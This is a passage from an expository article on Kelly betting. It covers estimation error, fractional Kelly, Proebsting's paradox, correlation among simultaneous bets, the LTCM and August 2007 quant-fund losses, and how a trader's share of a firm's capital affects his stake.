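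Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues, including Peters, addressed one of these objections in *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, published in July 2026, by updating participants' wealth after every trial. In a preregistered analysis, they estimated each participant's utility function separately for additive and multiplicative gambles, and found strong evidence for the shift that growth maximisation predicts. This makes it unlikely that the earlier result came only from the delayed payment of ten random outcomes. It is less clear whether the participants wanted growth or were warier of gambles that compound.

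*The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity in timed and non-timed respondents* (2022) tested the effect of time pressure on students in Brussels. The participants were economics undergraduates with formal training in this sort of problem, according to *The Brussels Experiment*, a blog post from the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. Time pressure made no difference to additive choices, but with multiplicative gambles, students who had to hurry were more likely to choose the option with the higher growth rate. That option always had the smaller variance, so a student who took the safer gamble out of nervousness would have looked like a growth maximiser. The lack of any effect in the additive gambles counts against this explanation but does not exclude it.

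Some experimental designs cannot distinguish between the theories, however many people take part. In *Distinguishing Risk Preferences using Repeated Gambles* (2023), Price and Connaughton simulated agents with different degrees of risk aversion choosing between a safe and a risky option, in settings ranging from additive to almost multiplicative. As the agents grew richer, they began to make the same choices, which made it harder to infer each agent's utility function. Experiments therefore need stakes that stay large relative to participants' wealth in the game.

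Even a perfect experiment of this kind would only show how people choose. If everyone turned out to maximise growth, that would show that few people have linear utility, but not that an agent with linear utility is making a mistake.

### Final wealth or growth rate

Ziemba quotes Markowitz's later, more careful account of the disagreement. If an investor's utility is the same function of final wealth however long the game lasts, the utility from the Kelly strategy does not approach the best achievable as the game gets longer. If utility is instead the same function of the growth rate achieved, the Kelly strategy becomes optimal as the game gets longer.

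Over ten tosses of the 60% coin, an agent's utility could instead be linear in the average factor by which its money grows per bet, which is the tenth root of the final multiple. Its utility is then 2 if it multiplies its bankroll by 1,024, 1 if the bankroll is unchanged, and 0 if it loses everything. Staking everything on each toss has an expected utility of 0.012, compared with 1.022 for the Kelly strategy and 1 for not betting. This agent is not linear in money. Over n bets, its utility for final money is V^(1/n), where V is the final bankroll as a multiple of the starting one, so its relative risk aversion is 1 − 1/n. That is 0.9 for ten bets and 0.99 for a hundred. In the ten-bet game it stakes about 22% of its bankroll each time, close to the Kelly fraction of 20%.

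Growth maximisers therefore recommend a smaller stake by giving the agent a different goal that makes it more averse to risking money the longer it expects to play. Breiman's theorem is a good reason to adopt that goal for anyone who wants to be almost sure of ending up richer than they otherwise would. The theorem shows a linear agent only how often it will lose, which it had already taken into account. Samuelson's argument shows that this agent is consistent, but not that anyone should be like it. A bettor who sees the ten-toss table and prefers the Kelly bettor's prospects does not have linear utility for sums of that size, and the near certainty of ending with nothing is a good reason for him to bet less.

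## When the edge is smaller than the bettor believes

A bettor who knows his edge can keep his stake below the critical fraction, but outside a casino he usually has to estimate the edge. A stake that is safe at the estimated edge can be ruinous at the true one. Suppose a bettor thinks a coin lands heads 53% of the time and stakes the Kelly fraction for that coin, 6%. If the coin really lands heads 51% of the time, the critical fraction is just under 4%, and his growth rate is −0.0006 per toss instead of the 0.0018 he expects. After 10,000 tosses, he expects a median bankroll of 66 million times his starting sum, but the true median is 0.24% of it, and he has about a 16% chance of being ahead.

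The bettor needs about 2,500 tosses to tell a 51% coin from a 53% coin, even if a gap of two standard deviations is enough to convince him. By then his median bankroll has fallen to 22% of what he started with.

### How large an error is too large

For small stakes on an even-money bet, the growth rate is about fm − f²/2, where m is the true edge. Suppose the bettor estimates the edge at mₑ and stakes c times the Kelly fraction for that estimate, so that f = c × mₑ. His growth rate is then about

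c × mₑ × (m − c × mₑ/2)

The bankroll's long-run growth rate is negative when the true edge is less than c/2 times the estimated edge, where c is the share of the estimated Kelly fraction that the bettor stakes. A bettor who stakes the full fraction shrinks his bankroll if the true edge is less than half of his estimate. If he stakes half the fraction, his bankroll shrinks only if the true edge is less than a quarter of his estimate. The 51% coin has a third of the edge he expected, so a 6% stake (full Kelly) ruins him, but a 3% stake (half Kelly) does not.

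Thorp compares stakes of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 times the estimated Kelly fraction when the true edge is 0.5, 1 or 1.5 times the estimate. The table shows his results and adds two rows for smaller edges. It gives growth as a multiple of the rate the bettor expects from the full Kelly stake.

| True edge (share of the estimate) | Half Kelly | Full Kelly | One and a half Kelly | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
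| 0 | −0.25 | −1 | −2.25 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 0.08 | −0.33 | −1.25 | 0.11 |
| 1/2 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 1½ | 1.25 | 2 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

Thorp recommends staking at least half the estimated Kelly fraction but less than all of it, and thinks this will probably reduce growth by no more than a quarter. The reduction is larger if the bettor underestimates the edge. When the true edge is one and a half times the estimate, half Kelly achieves only 56% of the best possible growth, though the bankroll still grows quickly.

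*Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (Aldous and Bruss, 2023) relates a full Kelly bettor's growth rate to his error in estimating the edge. In the notation used here, the rate is about (m² − e²)/2, where m is the true edge and e is the gap between the estimated and true edges. An error of a quarter of the edge reduces growth by only about a sixteenth, but an overestimate as large as the edge reduces it to about zero.

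A bettor can also lose growth when his estimates are right on average but vary from bet to bet, even if he sits out whenever they show no edge. With coins that land heads 51% of the time, a typical error of one percentage point in his estimate of that probability leaves him with 24% of the maximum growth rate. At about 1.2 points he has no growth, and at two points his growth rate is −0.0003 per bet.

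### Why estimates err upwards

Bettors choose the bets that look best to them, and a bet can look good because its edge is large or because the estimate is too high. Suppose someone tests 20 betting systems on 1,000 past games each, and none of them predicts better than a fair coin. On average, the best-looking system will have won about 53% of its games. If he then stakes 6% of his bankroll on each bet it recommends, his growth rate is −0.0018 per bet, and after 1,000 bets his median bankroll is about a sixth of the starting sum. Aldous and Bruss describe the same effect in an auction where each bidder offers what he thinks the item is worth to him. The winner pays his own estimate, so he loses money if it was too high, and the highest estimate usually is.

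The person on the other side of the bet may also know more. In another of Aldous and Bruss's models, two friends disagree about the probability of an event and bet at odds halfway between their estimates, staking more the more they disagree. Each expects to gain from every bet. If neither is biased, the more accurate friend gains on average, in proportion to the difference between the squares of their typical errors. If their errors are also independent and one friend's are typically twice as large as the other's, the less accurate friend loses $3 on average for every $5 he expects to win.

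Conditions also change after the bettor makes the estimate. Thorp notes that systems that work attract capital, which lowers their returns, and that past results may partly come from data mining or from rules that have since changed. Even in blackjack, where a player can calculate the odds, tiredness and mistakes lower the true edge.

A Kelly calculation can go badly wrong when it relies on good recent data. In 1997 Thorp's colleague Art Quaife calculated the Kelly portfolio for a company from 63 months of returns, taken from what Thorp calls the greatest bull market in history. With no limit on borrowing, the calculated portfolio held shares worth about 20 times the company's capital. Thorp thought holding it would be foolish. A 5% fall would have wiped the company out, and the S&P 500 had fallen about 20% in a day in October 1987. With borrowing limited to the company's own capital, the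 best portfolio had an expected growth rate of 0.62 a year, which fell to 0.19 when Quaife assumed more cautious returns.

Rare losses are especially easy to miss. Suppose a bet earns 10% nineteen times in twenty and otherwise loses the whole stake. Its Kelly fraction is 45%. But 36% of samples of 20 such bets contain no loss, and a Kelly bettor who estimates the probabilities from one of those samples will stake everything. Hsieh, Barmish and Gubner (2017), in *Kelly Betting Can Be Too Conservative*, also find that stakes calculated from samples can be much larger than those calculated from the true probabilities. But they conclude that a bettor who uses the true Kelly stake misses "golden" opportunities. The larger stakes might appeal to someone who will bet only a few times, but anyone who keeps staking everything on such a bet will eventually lose it all.

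A bettor who has the right probabilities can still overbet by setting the stake to the mean return divided by the variance. Hsieh and Barmish give the example of a bet that gains 15% with a probability of 95% and loses 95% otherwise. This rule gives a stake of 165% of the bankroll. Even a stake of 100% has a growth rate of −0.017, compared with 0.040 at the best stake of 67%. If the chance of the large loss is really 10%, the bet still has an edge of 4%, but the growth rate at a 67% stake falls to −0.015.

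### How much to shrink the stake

Suppose a bettor's estimates of the edge are right on average but have a standard deviation of σ around the true edge m, and he stakes k times each estimate. Ignoring the bets he would sit out, his average growth rate is about

k × m² − k² × (m² + σ²)/2

This is highest when

k = m² / (m² + σ²)

The best k is below 1 whenever there is any error, because shrinking the stakes also reduces their scatter around the right stake. The LessWrong post *never go full kelly* takes its rule of thumb for k from *Optimal Betting Under Parameter Uncertainty* (2013). In that paper, Baker and McHale found that shrinking the stake did better than the unadjusted Kelly stake in simulations and on tennis betting data. If the typical error is as large as the edge, the rule halves the stake. On the series of 51% coins with one-point errors, that raises the growth rate from 24%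 to 60% of the maximum. Thorp's rough figures for the S&P 500 put its return at 5 points a year above Treasury bills, with a standard deviation of 15%. Thirty years of data leave an error of about 2.7 points in the average, so the rule cuts the stake by 23%.

Aldous and Bruss found it difficult to improve on the unadjusted rule, probably because the right discount depends on the true edge, which the bettor does not know. If the coins land heads 53% of the time and the bettor's estimates are typically off by one percentage point, halving every stake lowers growth from 89% to 72% of the maximum.

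Abram, a commenter on the LessWrong post, objects that uncertainty about a probability is no reason to stake less, because the probability already includes it. If a coin is equally likely to be a 49% or a 57% coin, the bettor should treat it as a 53% coin. If each flip uses a new coin of this kind, a 6% stake does give the highest growth rate. *Portfolio choice and the Bayesian Kelly criterion* (Browne and Whitt, 1996) studies a bettor with logarithmic utility whose edge is an unknown random quantity. His expected growth on the next bet depends only on the average probability of winning, given the results so far, so he stakes the Kelly fraction for that average and revises it as new results come in.

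Both sides can be right because they assume different things about the estimates. Aldous and Bruss call estimates calibrated if events rated at 53% happen 53% of the time, and unbiased if the estimates for events with a true probability of 53% average 53%. Abram assumes calibrated estimates, while the shrinkage rule assumes unbiased ones. The two are almost the same when errors are small, but a bettor's errors are often as large as his edges. Suppose his true edges are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the errors in his unbiased estimates have the same standard deviation. Coins he rates at 52% will land heads only 51% of the time. He should stake 2% of his bankroll, which is both the full Kelly fraction for 51% and half the Kelly fraction for 52%. If he makes no correction and stakes 4%, his bankroll does not grow.

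Tests on real bets favour smaller stakes than Kelly. Metel (2017), in *Kelly betting on horse races with uncertainty in probability estimates*, got the highest returns from a method that allowed for errors in the probabilities and bet much less than the standard Kelly rule. Uhrín, Šourek and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal sports betting strategies in practice*, found that an adaptive method of betting a fraction of the Kelly stake worked well across most settings in tests on horse racing, basketball and football. These results do not show whether smaller stakes helped because the estimates were uncertain or because they were too high. *Modified Kelly Criteria*, a paper on sports betting, derives stakes below Kelly in every case it studies, but their size depends heavily on how the bettor weighs different kinds of error. Lillo, Mazzarisi and Tsaknaki (2025), in *Tackling estimation risk in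 Kelly investing using options*, suggest adding an option to the portfolio, which in a simple model with two outcomes can protect its growth against errors in the estimates.

### Fractional Kelly and its price

Fractional Kelly means always staking the same share of the Kelly fraction, most often half. Half Kelly keeps three quarters of the maximum growth rate and halves the volatility. After 10,000 tosses of the 51% coin, the standard deviation of the logarithm of the bankroll is 1 with half Kelly and 2 with full Kelly. A quarter of Kelly keeps 44% of the growth, and the bankroll still grows as long as the estimated edge is less than eight times the true edge.

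Smaller swings also shorten the time it takes to be fairly sure of a profit. Thorp calculates that a full Kelly investor whose capital grows at 10% a year needs 80 years to have a 98% chance of being ahead. He gives 27 years for half Kelly, but that assumes the half Kelly investor's capital also grows at 10%. If both hold the same investment, the half Kelly investor's capital grows at 7.5% a year and the wait is about 36 years.

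In an example from Uhrín and colleagues, half Kelly avoids a long-run loss that full Kelly would cause. A coin lands heads 60% of the time. The bettor thinks it is 55%, while the bookmaker thinks it is 65% and sets odds with a 5% margin. A winning $1 bet on tails returns $2.71, so the bettor is right that tails is a good bet, but he estimates the edge at 22% when it is about 8%. His full Kelly stake is 13% of his bankroll, which gives a growth rate of −0.003, while half that stake gives 0.002.

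Fractional Kelly can also come from giving weight to the market's opinion. *never go full kelly* points out that if a bettor takes a weighted average of his own probability and the one implied by the odds, then bets full Kelly on the result, his stake equals his original Kelly stake multiplied by the weight he gave his own probability. Before the 2020 US presidential election, betting markets gave Joe Biden about a 60% chance and the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight about 90%. A full-Kelly bettor who fully trusted the site would have staked 75% of his bankroll, while one who trusted both equally would have put the chance at 75% and staked 37.5%. If the bettor's errors are independent of the market's, the right weight depends on the sizes of both. A bettor whose errors are typically twice as large as the market's should stake a fifth of his original Kelly stake.

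### Proebsting's paradox

A bettor may also be wrong about what odds he will be offered next. The computer scientist Todd Proebsting described a puzzle about this in an email to Thorp, who published it in 2008. Zambrano (2014), in *Subtle price discrimination and surplus extraction under uncertainty*, works through it. A bettor thinks an event has a 50% chance of happening. At odds of 2 to 1, his Kelly stake is 25% of his wealth, and at 5 to 1 it is 40%. Suppose he is offered 2 to 1, stakes 25%, and is then offered 5 to 1 on the same event. To choose a further stake f, he maximises

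½ ln(0.75 − f) + ½ ln(1.5 + 5f)

The best additional stake f is 22.5%, which brings his total to 47.5%, more than he would have staked if he had been offered 5 to 1 from the start.

He stakes more because the new odds have made him poorer. Getting out of his 2 to 1 bet at those odds would cost him 12.5% of his original wealth. He would then stake 40% of the remaining 87.5%, which is 35% of his original wealth, so the loss and the stake add up to 47.5%. He ends with 2.625 times his original wealth if he wins and 0.525 times if he loses, compared with 3 and 0.6 if he had waited for the better odds.

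Thorp extended the puzzle to successive odds of 2 to 1, 4 to 1, 8 to 1 and so on. At each offer the bettor stakes a quarter of his remaining money, so after ten offers he has a 50% chance of losing 94% of his wealth. If he wins, he has 58 times what he started with, so each extra bet is an improvement by his own standard. Zambrano shows that a bookmaker can also choose odds that lead the bettor to risk almost everything while his expected growth stays close to zero. Fractional Kelly does not prevent this. Every risk-averse bettor who maximises expected utility also stakes more in total when offered 2 to 1 and then 5 to 1 than when offered only 5 to 1.

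A bettor who expects better odds can wait for them. If he thinks there is an even chance of being offered 5 to 1 later, his best stake at 2 to 1 is zero. He can also ask why the odds keep improving, since the bookmaker may know something he does not. Zambrano shows that fractional Kelly amounts to trusting one's own estimate a little less as the odds get better, but this adjustment is too weak to limit the total stake. Only bettors who quickly become pessimistic as the odds improve have such a limit.

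### Linear utility and an uncertain edge

A bettor with linear utility avoids Proebsting's paradox by staking everything at 2 to 1. Uncertainty about the edge doesn't reduce his stake, because his expected profit is the stake times his average estimate of the edge. He stakes everything whenever that average is positive.

Uncertainty about the odds of winning can make a series of bets more attractive to a bettor with linear utility. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 41% of the time or one that lands heads 61% of the time, which averages 51%, and he can bet on heads ten times at even odds. Staking everything each time multiplies his money by 3.72 on average, compared with 1.22 for a coin that he knows to be 51%. The gain comes from the chance that he has the better coin, which is much more likely to land heads ten times in a row. His chance of finishing with any money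 is still only 0.36%.

The usual corrections for an overestimated edge also don't change his stake. Halving an estimate of 6% leaves 3%, and averaging his own probability with the one implied by the odds leaves some edge as long as he gives his own any weight. He stakes less than everything only if the correction lowers his average estimate of the edge to zero or below, for instance by allowing for a bookmaker's margin that he had ignored.

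## How correlation turns many small bets into one large one

A bettor who knows the exact edge on every bet can still stake too much if he makes several bets at once and they tend to win or lose together. Suppose he stakes 1% of his bankroll on each of twenty 51% coins, which is half the Kelly fraction for each. If the coins are independent, his bankroll grows quickly. If they always land the same way, he has in effect staked 20% on one coin, ten times the Kelly fraction, and his bankroll shrinks towards zero. The correlation ρ between two bets measures how strongly they tend to win or lose together. It is 0 for independent bets, 1 for bets that always have the same result, and negative for bets that tend to have opposite results.

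### Two coins at once

Thorp works out the stakes that maximise growth when two favourable coins are tossed at the same time. If the coins are independent and have the same edge m, the best stake on each is m/(1 + m²) of the bankroll. With 51% coins, this is 1.9992%, compared with 2% if the coins are tossed one after the other. With 60% coins, it is 19.2% compared with 20%. The stakes are slightly smaller because the bettor must choose the second before knowing the result of the first.

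If the two coins always land the same way, they amount to a single bet in two halves, so the best stake on each is m/2. For correlations in between, Thorp's solution for two identical coins can be rearranged as

f* = m / (1 + m² + ρ(1 − m²))

which is about m/(1 + ρ) when the edge is small. At a correlation of 0.5, the bettor should cut each stake by about a third.

Simultaneous blackjack hands are independent if they are at different tables, but hands at the same table are correlated because they all play against the same dealer's cards. Thorp cites Griffin's estimate that the correlation between them is 0.5. Five players who share a bankroll can each bet nearly the full Kelly fraction at separate tables, but at the same table each should bet about a third of it.

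A bettor can put much more of his money at risk when his bets are independent than when they are correlated. In 1994 Thorp tested a sports betting system with a $50,000 bankroll. He usually placed five to fifteen bets a day, mostly on different games, and staked about $20,000 a day in total, with an average edge of about 6%. After 101 days he had made $123,000. He found that the right stakes were only moderately smaller than for single bets, but this does not hold for many independent bets with large edges. With twenty independent coins that each have a 60% chance of winning, the stakes would be about 20% each, or four times the bankroll in total, so a bettor who cannot borrow has to keep each stake just under 5%.

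Negative correlation allows even larger stakes. Suppose two coins each win 51% of the time but never lose together. Both win 2% of the time, and otherwise one wins and the other loses. A bettor can stake half his bankroll on each, doubling his money in 2% of rounds and breaking even in the rest. Investors get close to this by hedging. In 1983, when the telephone company AT&T was about to split up, Thorp's partnership bought $330 million of its old shares while selling short $332.5 million of shares in the new AT&T and the seven regional companies that would replace the old one. Both sides represented the same businesses, so the partnership could lock in the difference in price.

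### The growth rate for many bets

Suppose a bettor stakes a fraction f of his bankroll on each of n even-money bets with the same small edge m, and that every pair of bets has correlation ρ. His expected return is nfm, whatever the correlation. The variance of his return has two parts. The n individual bets contribute about f² each. The n(n − 1) ordered pairs contribute about ρf² each, because a correlated pair adds to the swings. The total is nf²(1 + (n − 1)ρ). By the rule that growth is roughly the mean return minus half the variance,

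g ≈ nfm − nf²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/2

This is highest when each stake is

f* = m / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

and it reaches zero at about twice that stake. The best total stake, nf*, rises as the bettor adds more bets, but when ρ is positive it never exceeds m/ρ. The table shows the best total stake on 51% coins.

| Number of simultaneous bets | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 4% | 3.6% | 2.7% |
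| 5 | 10% | 7.1% | 3.3% |
| 20 | 40% | 13.8% | 3.8% |
| 100 | just under 100% | 18.3% | 3.96% |
| Limit | none | 20% | 4% |

(The formula gives 200% for a hundred independent bets, which would require borrowing.)

When bets have a correlation of 0.5, a bettor with a hundred 51% bets should stake only slightly more in total than one with twenty. If he stakes more than about 8% of his bankroll in total, it will shrink in the long run, no matter how many bets he splits the money across.

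Medo, Yeung and Zhang (2008), in *How to quantify the influence of correlations on investment diversification*, express the same result as an effective number of bets. They show that n equally correlated bets are worth only as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With many bets this approaches 1/ρ, so an unlimited supply of bets with a correlation of 0.5 is worth two independent bets. The best growth rate is about m²/2 times the effective number.

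### Twenty bets at 1% each

The next table applies the formula to the bettor with 1% of his bankroll on each of twenty 51% coins. Each round, he settles all twenty bets before making twenty new ones of the same kind. In every row, his expected return is 0.4% per round, so his expected bankroll after 100 rounds is 1.49 times the starting sum.

| Correlation | Effective number of bets | Standard deviation of return per round | Growth rate per round | Median bankroll after 100 rounds (start = 1) |
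|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 4.5% | 0.30% | 1.35 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 7.6% | 0.11% | 1.12 |
| 0.16 | 5 | 8.9% | about 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 14.5% | −0.65% | 0.52 |
| 1 | 1 | 20% | −1.6% | 0.20 |

If the coins are independent, betting 1% of the bankroll on each of twenty coins at once is about as good as betting 1% on them one after another. The growth rate turns negative above a correlation of 3/19, or about 0.16, which is low enough to be hard to notice. At a correlation of 0.5, the median bankroll after 1,000 rounds is about 0.15% of the starting sum, while the expected bankroll is about 54 times the starting sum.

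Medo and colleagues model such correlation with a hidden coin toss that each bet tends to follow. For the 51% coins to have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, each must match the hidden coin about 85% of the time. The hidden coin lands on the losing side in 49% of rounds. In those rounds about 17 of the 20 bets lose, which costs the bettor about 14% of his bankroll.

The growth formula is an approximation for small returns. In the hidden-coin model with a correlation of 0.5, the exact growth rate is −0.66% per round, and the formula gives −0.65%. With ten bets, Medo and colleagues found their formula for the effective number of bets accurate for coins that win up to 60% of the time. For coins that win 70% of the time, it was less accurate at correlations between 0.1 and 0.4, where the best stakes add up to more than 80% of the bankroll.

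Thorp warns that an exact answer requires the probability of every combination of results, not just the correlation. In a second model, for example, the twenty coins are independent in half of all rounds and all copy a single coin in the other half. The correlation is again 0.5, and at 1% stakes the growth rate is almost the same, −0.67%. But if the bettor stakes 4.5% on each coin, he loses 90% of his bankroll in about a quarter of rounds, compared with about 2% in the hidden-coin model.

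### Assuming that bets are independent

A bettor who treats n correlated bets as independent will stake the full Kelly fraction on each. By the growth formula, his bankroll then shrinks in the long run if the correlation between bets is above 1/(n − 1). For twenty bets, that threshold is about 0.05.

Overestimating the correlation reduces growth much less than underestimating it. Suppose a bettor faces ten bets, each with a 51% chance of winning, with a true correlation of 0.2 between them. A bettor who assumes a correlation of 0.4 stakes too little and gets about 85% of the best possible growth, while one who assumes zero stakes too much and has a growth rate of −0.16% per round. Medo and colleagues found the same pattern in calculations with 55% coins.

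Rare rounds in which all the bets move together are as easy to miss in past results as the rare losses of a single bet. Suppose the twenty coins all land the same way in one round out of twenty and are independent otherwise. A bettor who stakes 2% of his bankroll on each coin has a slightly negative growth rate, and he loses 40% of his bankroll in about half of the rounds in which the coins all match.

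From April 2004 to December 2007, the daily returns of the 30 companies in the Dow Jones Industrial Average had an average correlation of 0.32. By Medo and colleagues' formula, an equal investment in all 30 was as diversified as about 2.9 independent investments, and ten of them would have given about 2.6. They also followed twenty of these companies back to 1973, allowing unequal investments chosen to reduce risk. The effective number of independent investments ranged from nearly seven in 1994 to about two around the crash of October 1987. An investor who relied on the correlations of a calm year would therefore have been less diversified than expected during the crash.

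### Why a linear agent ignores correlation

The expected value of a sum of bets is the sum of their expected values, whether or not the bets are correlated. In the growth formula, ρ appears only in the variance, which an agent with linear utility ignores. If such an agent has $100 and twenty 51% coins, its expected wealth after betting is $102 whether it puts $5 on each coin or $100 on one. If the coins are independent, spreading the money cuts the chance of losing everything in that round from 49% to about one in 1.6 million, but the agent would pay nothing for this reduction.

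The agent is also willing to diversify, as long as the edges are equal. But if one coin lands heads 51.1% of the time, the agent puts the whole $100 on that coin, which raises its expected final sum by 19 cents compared with spreading the money equally.

A risk-averse agent does care about correlation, to a degree that depends on its relative risk aversion, γ. For small edges it stakes about 1/γ times as much as a Kelly bettor, so its total stake on many correlated bets approaches m/(γρ). With γ = 2 and a correlation of 0.5, that limit is 2% of the bankroll, however many 51% coins it bets on. As γ falls towards zero, the limit rises above the whole bankroll, and correlation no longer restricts the agent's total stake.

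### Long-Term Capital Management, 1998

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a hedge fund that began in 1994. In much of its trading, as in Thorp's AT&T trade, it held one security and sold a similar one short, expecting the gap between their prices to close. The main official account is *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a report by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, a committee of senior US financial regulators.

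After fees, the fund earned about 40% in both 1995 and 1996 and slightly less than 20% in 1997. At the end of 1997 it returned $2.7 billion to investors, which cut its capital by 36% to $4.8 billion. It apparently kept its positions the same size, so its bets grew by more than half as a share of capital. At the end of August 1998 it held over $125 billion in assets, more than 25 times its capital at the start of the year.

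The fund reportedly had over 60,000 trades on its books, in government bonds, mortgages, company shares and derivatives across North America, Europe and Asia. It claimed that it was about as risky as an investment in the S&P 500 without borrowing, and that its returns were almost uncorrelated with share prices. But most of its trades depended on the same bet, that investors would accept a smaller premium for holding assets that were risky or hard to sell.

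On 17 August 1998 Russia devalued the rouble and suspended payments on some of its debt. Investors everywhere moved into the safest assets, and the premiums widened in many markets at once. LTCM lost $1.8 billion in August, which was 44% of its $4.1 billion in capital at the end of July but only about 1.4% of its assets. In September, fourteen banks and securities firms put in about $3.6 billion to prevent a default and took 90% of the fund. The Working Group concluded that portfolios like LTCM's were "less well diversified than assumed".

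One bad month does not show that LTCM's total stake was above the critical fraction, which also depends on its edge. Correlation was also only one cause of the fund's collapse. The fund could not sell its large positions quickly without moving prices against itself, and its lenders demanded more collateral as its losses grew. Leverage made these problems much more dangerous, and the managers had judged that leverage safe partly because they thought the trades were largely unrelated.

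### The quantitative funds, August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, several hedge funds that chose shares by computer model had unprecedented losses. They held some shares and sold others short in equal amounts, so that a general rise or fall in the market would have little effect on them. Many held hundreds of positions. According to press reports, they had lost between 5% and 30% so far that month.

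The funds did not publish their trades, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy of the same general type. Each day it bought the shares that had done worst the day before and sold short those that had done best. It lost 1.2% on Tuesday 7 August, 2.8% on Wednesday and 2.9% on Thursday. Its daily return had a standard deviation of about 0.5% in 2006.

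Competition had made such strategies less profitable, and Khandani and Lo argue that funds borrowed more to compensate. The simulated strategy's average daily return fell from 0.57% in 1998 to 0.15% in 2006. To earn as much in 2006 as in 1998, a fund would have needed leverage of about 8 to 1, meaning $4 of shares held and $4 sold short for each dollar of capital. At that leverage, the strategy lost about a quarter of its capital in the three days and then gained 23.7% on Friday. A fund that kept all its positions recovered most of its loss, but one that had reduced its positions on Wednesday or Thursday to limit its risk missed part of the rebound.

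The S&P 500 rose on the Tuesday and Wednesday, so a general fall in the market cannot explain the first losses. Khandani and Lo propose that at least one large fund had to close its positions quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage investments. Its selling pushed down the prices of shares it owned, and its buying to close short positions pushed up the prices of shares it had bet against. Funds with similar models had made similar bets, so they lost money too, and when they cut their own positions they moved prices further in the same direction.

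If this is right, the funds' bets were correlated because of who held them. A fund could have examined years of share prices and found little common risk, because the danger came from other funds' borrowing and need to sell. The same simulated strategy had shown no sign of trouble in August and September 1998, when LTCM was close to collapse.

The evidence is indirect, and Khandani and Lo call their explanation tentative. The quick rebound supports it, since a lasting change in the value of the shares would not have reversed on Friday. Khandani and Lo (2011) later studied records of individual transactions and attributed the losses to two causes. Funds had been reducing their positions through July and the first week of August, and from 8 August the traders who normally stood ready to buy and sell withdrew their money for a time. They also found evidence, using simulated portfolios, that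 the selling continued until the end of 2007.

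## A trader with a small share of a firm, and an owner who stakes all of it

Unlike the managers of LTCM, who controlled all of their fund's capital, a trader at a large firm controls only a small share of the firm's. He can often ignore risk and maximize expected profit, even if the owners are risk-averse. How much he can stake this way depends on his capital share, s (the fraction of the firm's capital he controls), and on what the firm's other traders are betting on.

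### What a risk costs

A risk-averse agent values a bet at less than its expected profit, and the difference is the cost of the risk. In 1964 the statistician John Pratt showed that for a small bet this cost is about the variance of the profit divided by twice the agent's risk tolerance, a sum of money that grows with the agent's willingness to take risks. Smith (2004), in *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes*, gives a rough way to find it. An agent with a risk tolerance of $1 million is indifferent to an even chance of winning $1 million or losing $500,000. With logarithmic utility, doubling and halving one's wealth cancel out, so the risk tolerance is simply the agent's capital:

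cost of risk ≈ variance / (2 × capital)

For any other relative risk aversion γ, the cost is γ times as large.

Suppose a firm with logarithmic utility can stake $1 million on the 51% coin. The expected profit is $20,000 and the variance is about 10¹² squared dollars. The table shows what the bet is worth to firms of different sizes.

| Firm's capital | Stake as a share of capital | Cost of the risk | Value of the bet after that cost |
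|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 10% | $50,000 | −$30,000 |
| $25 million | 4% | $20,000 | 0 |
| $50 million | 2% | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| $1 billion | 0.1% | $500 | $19,500 |
| $10 billion | 0.01% | $50 | $19,950 |

A trader at the largest firm who ignores risk overvalues this bet by $50. The same trader at the smallest firm would take a bet that he should refuse. For a firm with $25 million, the stake equals the critical fraction, and the cost of the risk equals the expected profit.

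Expected profit grows in proportion to the stake, but variance grows with its square, so a risk-averse agent should take at least a tiny share of any favourable bet. The blog post *Art of risking everything* (2024) credits this result to Pratt and adds that it helps only when the bet is highly divisible.

Bernoulli's point about tiny stakes also applies to a trader who controls a tiny part of a firm with logarithmic utility. If he has 0.1% of the firm's capital and loses all of it, the next dollar becomes about 0.1% more valuable to the firm, and if he doubles it, about 0.1% less valuable, so he can treat the firm's utility as linear. This local risk neutrality does not extend to bets large enough to change the firm's fortunes.

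### The capital-share rule

A trader's book is the capital that the firm lets him stake. If he stakes the whole book on one even-money bet, the firm has staked a fraction s of its own capital. The firm's Kelly fraction for that bet equals the edge, m, so the bet is within the firm's Kelly stake only if

s ≤ m

With the 51% coin, a trader can stake everything he controls if he controls no more than 2% of the firm, which is $200 million at a firm with $10 billion. If he controls between 2% and just under 4% and stakes it all, the firm still grows in the long run, but it would grow faster and more safely if he staked less. If he controls more than that and stakes it all, the firm shrinks in the long run. If he stakes only part of his book, the rule applies to the part he stakes. A firm with relative risk aversion γ should replace m with about m/γ.

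An owner who stakes everything has a capital share of 1, so the rule requires an edge of 100%, meaning a bet that cannot lose. Advice that suits a trader with 1% of a firm can therefore ruin someone who applies it to a whole firm, however good they are at finding favourable bets.

A firm can grow much more slowly if it tells its traders to be cautious with their own books. Suppose a firm with $10 billion has 1,000 traders with $10 million each, and each round every trader finds an independent even-money bet with a 51% chance of winning. If they all stake their whole books, the firm's growth rate is about 1.95% per round. If each stakes the Kelly fraction of his own book, which is $200,000, the firm risks 2% of its capital and its growth rate is about 0.04% per round.

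There is some evidence that real traders err by betting too little. According to *Red-Blooded Risk*, a book by a Wall Street quantitative analyst, analysts kept careful records of everyone's bets and found that even the best traders almost always bet less than the Kelly amount. Their desks would have made more money if they had bet more on average. The traders also bet more when they were wrong than when they were right, and the most prudent occasionally made huge bets that no theory could justify. A firm with traders like these gains from telling them to worry less about small losses, but it also needs a way to stop the occasional huge bet.

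### Funding a trader again

A trader who loses his book has lost a small part of the firm's capital, and the firm can give him another book, but an owner who stakes everything and loses has nothing left to start again with.

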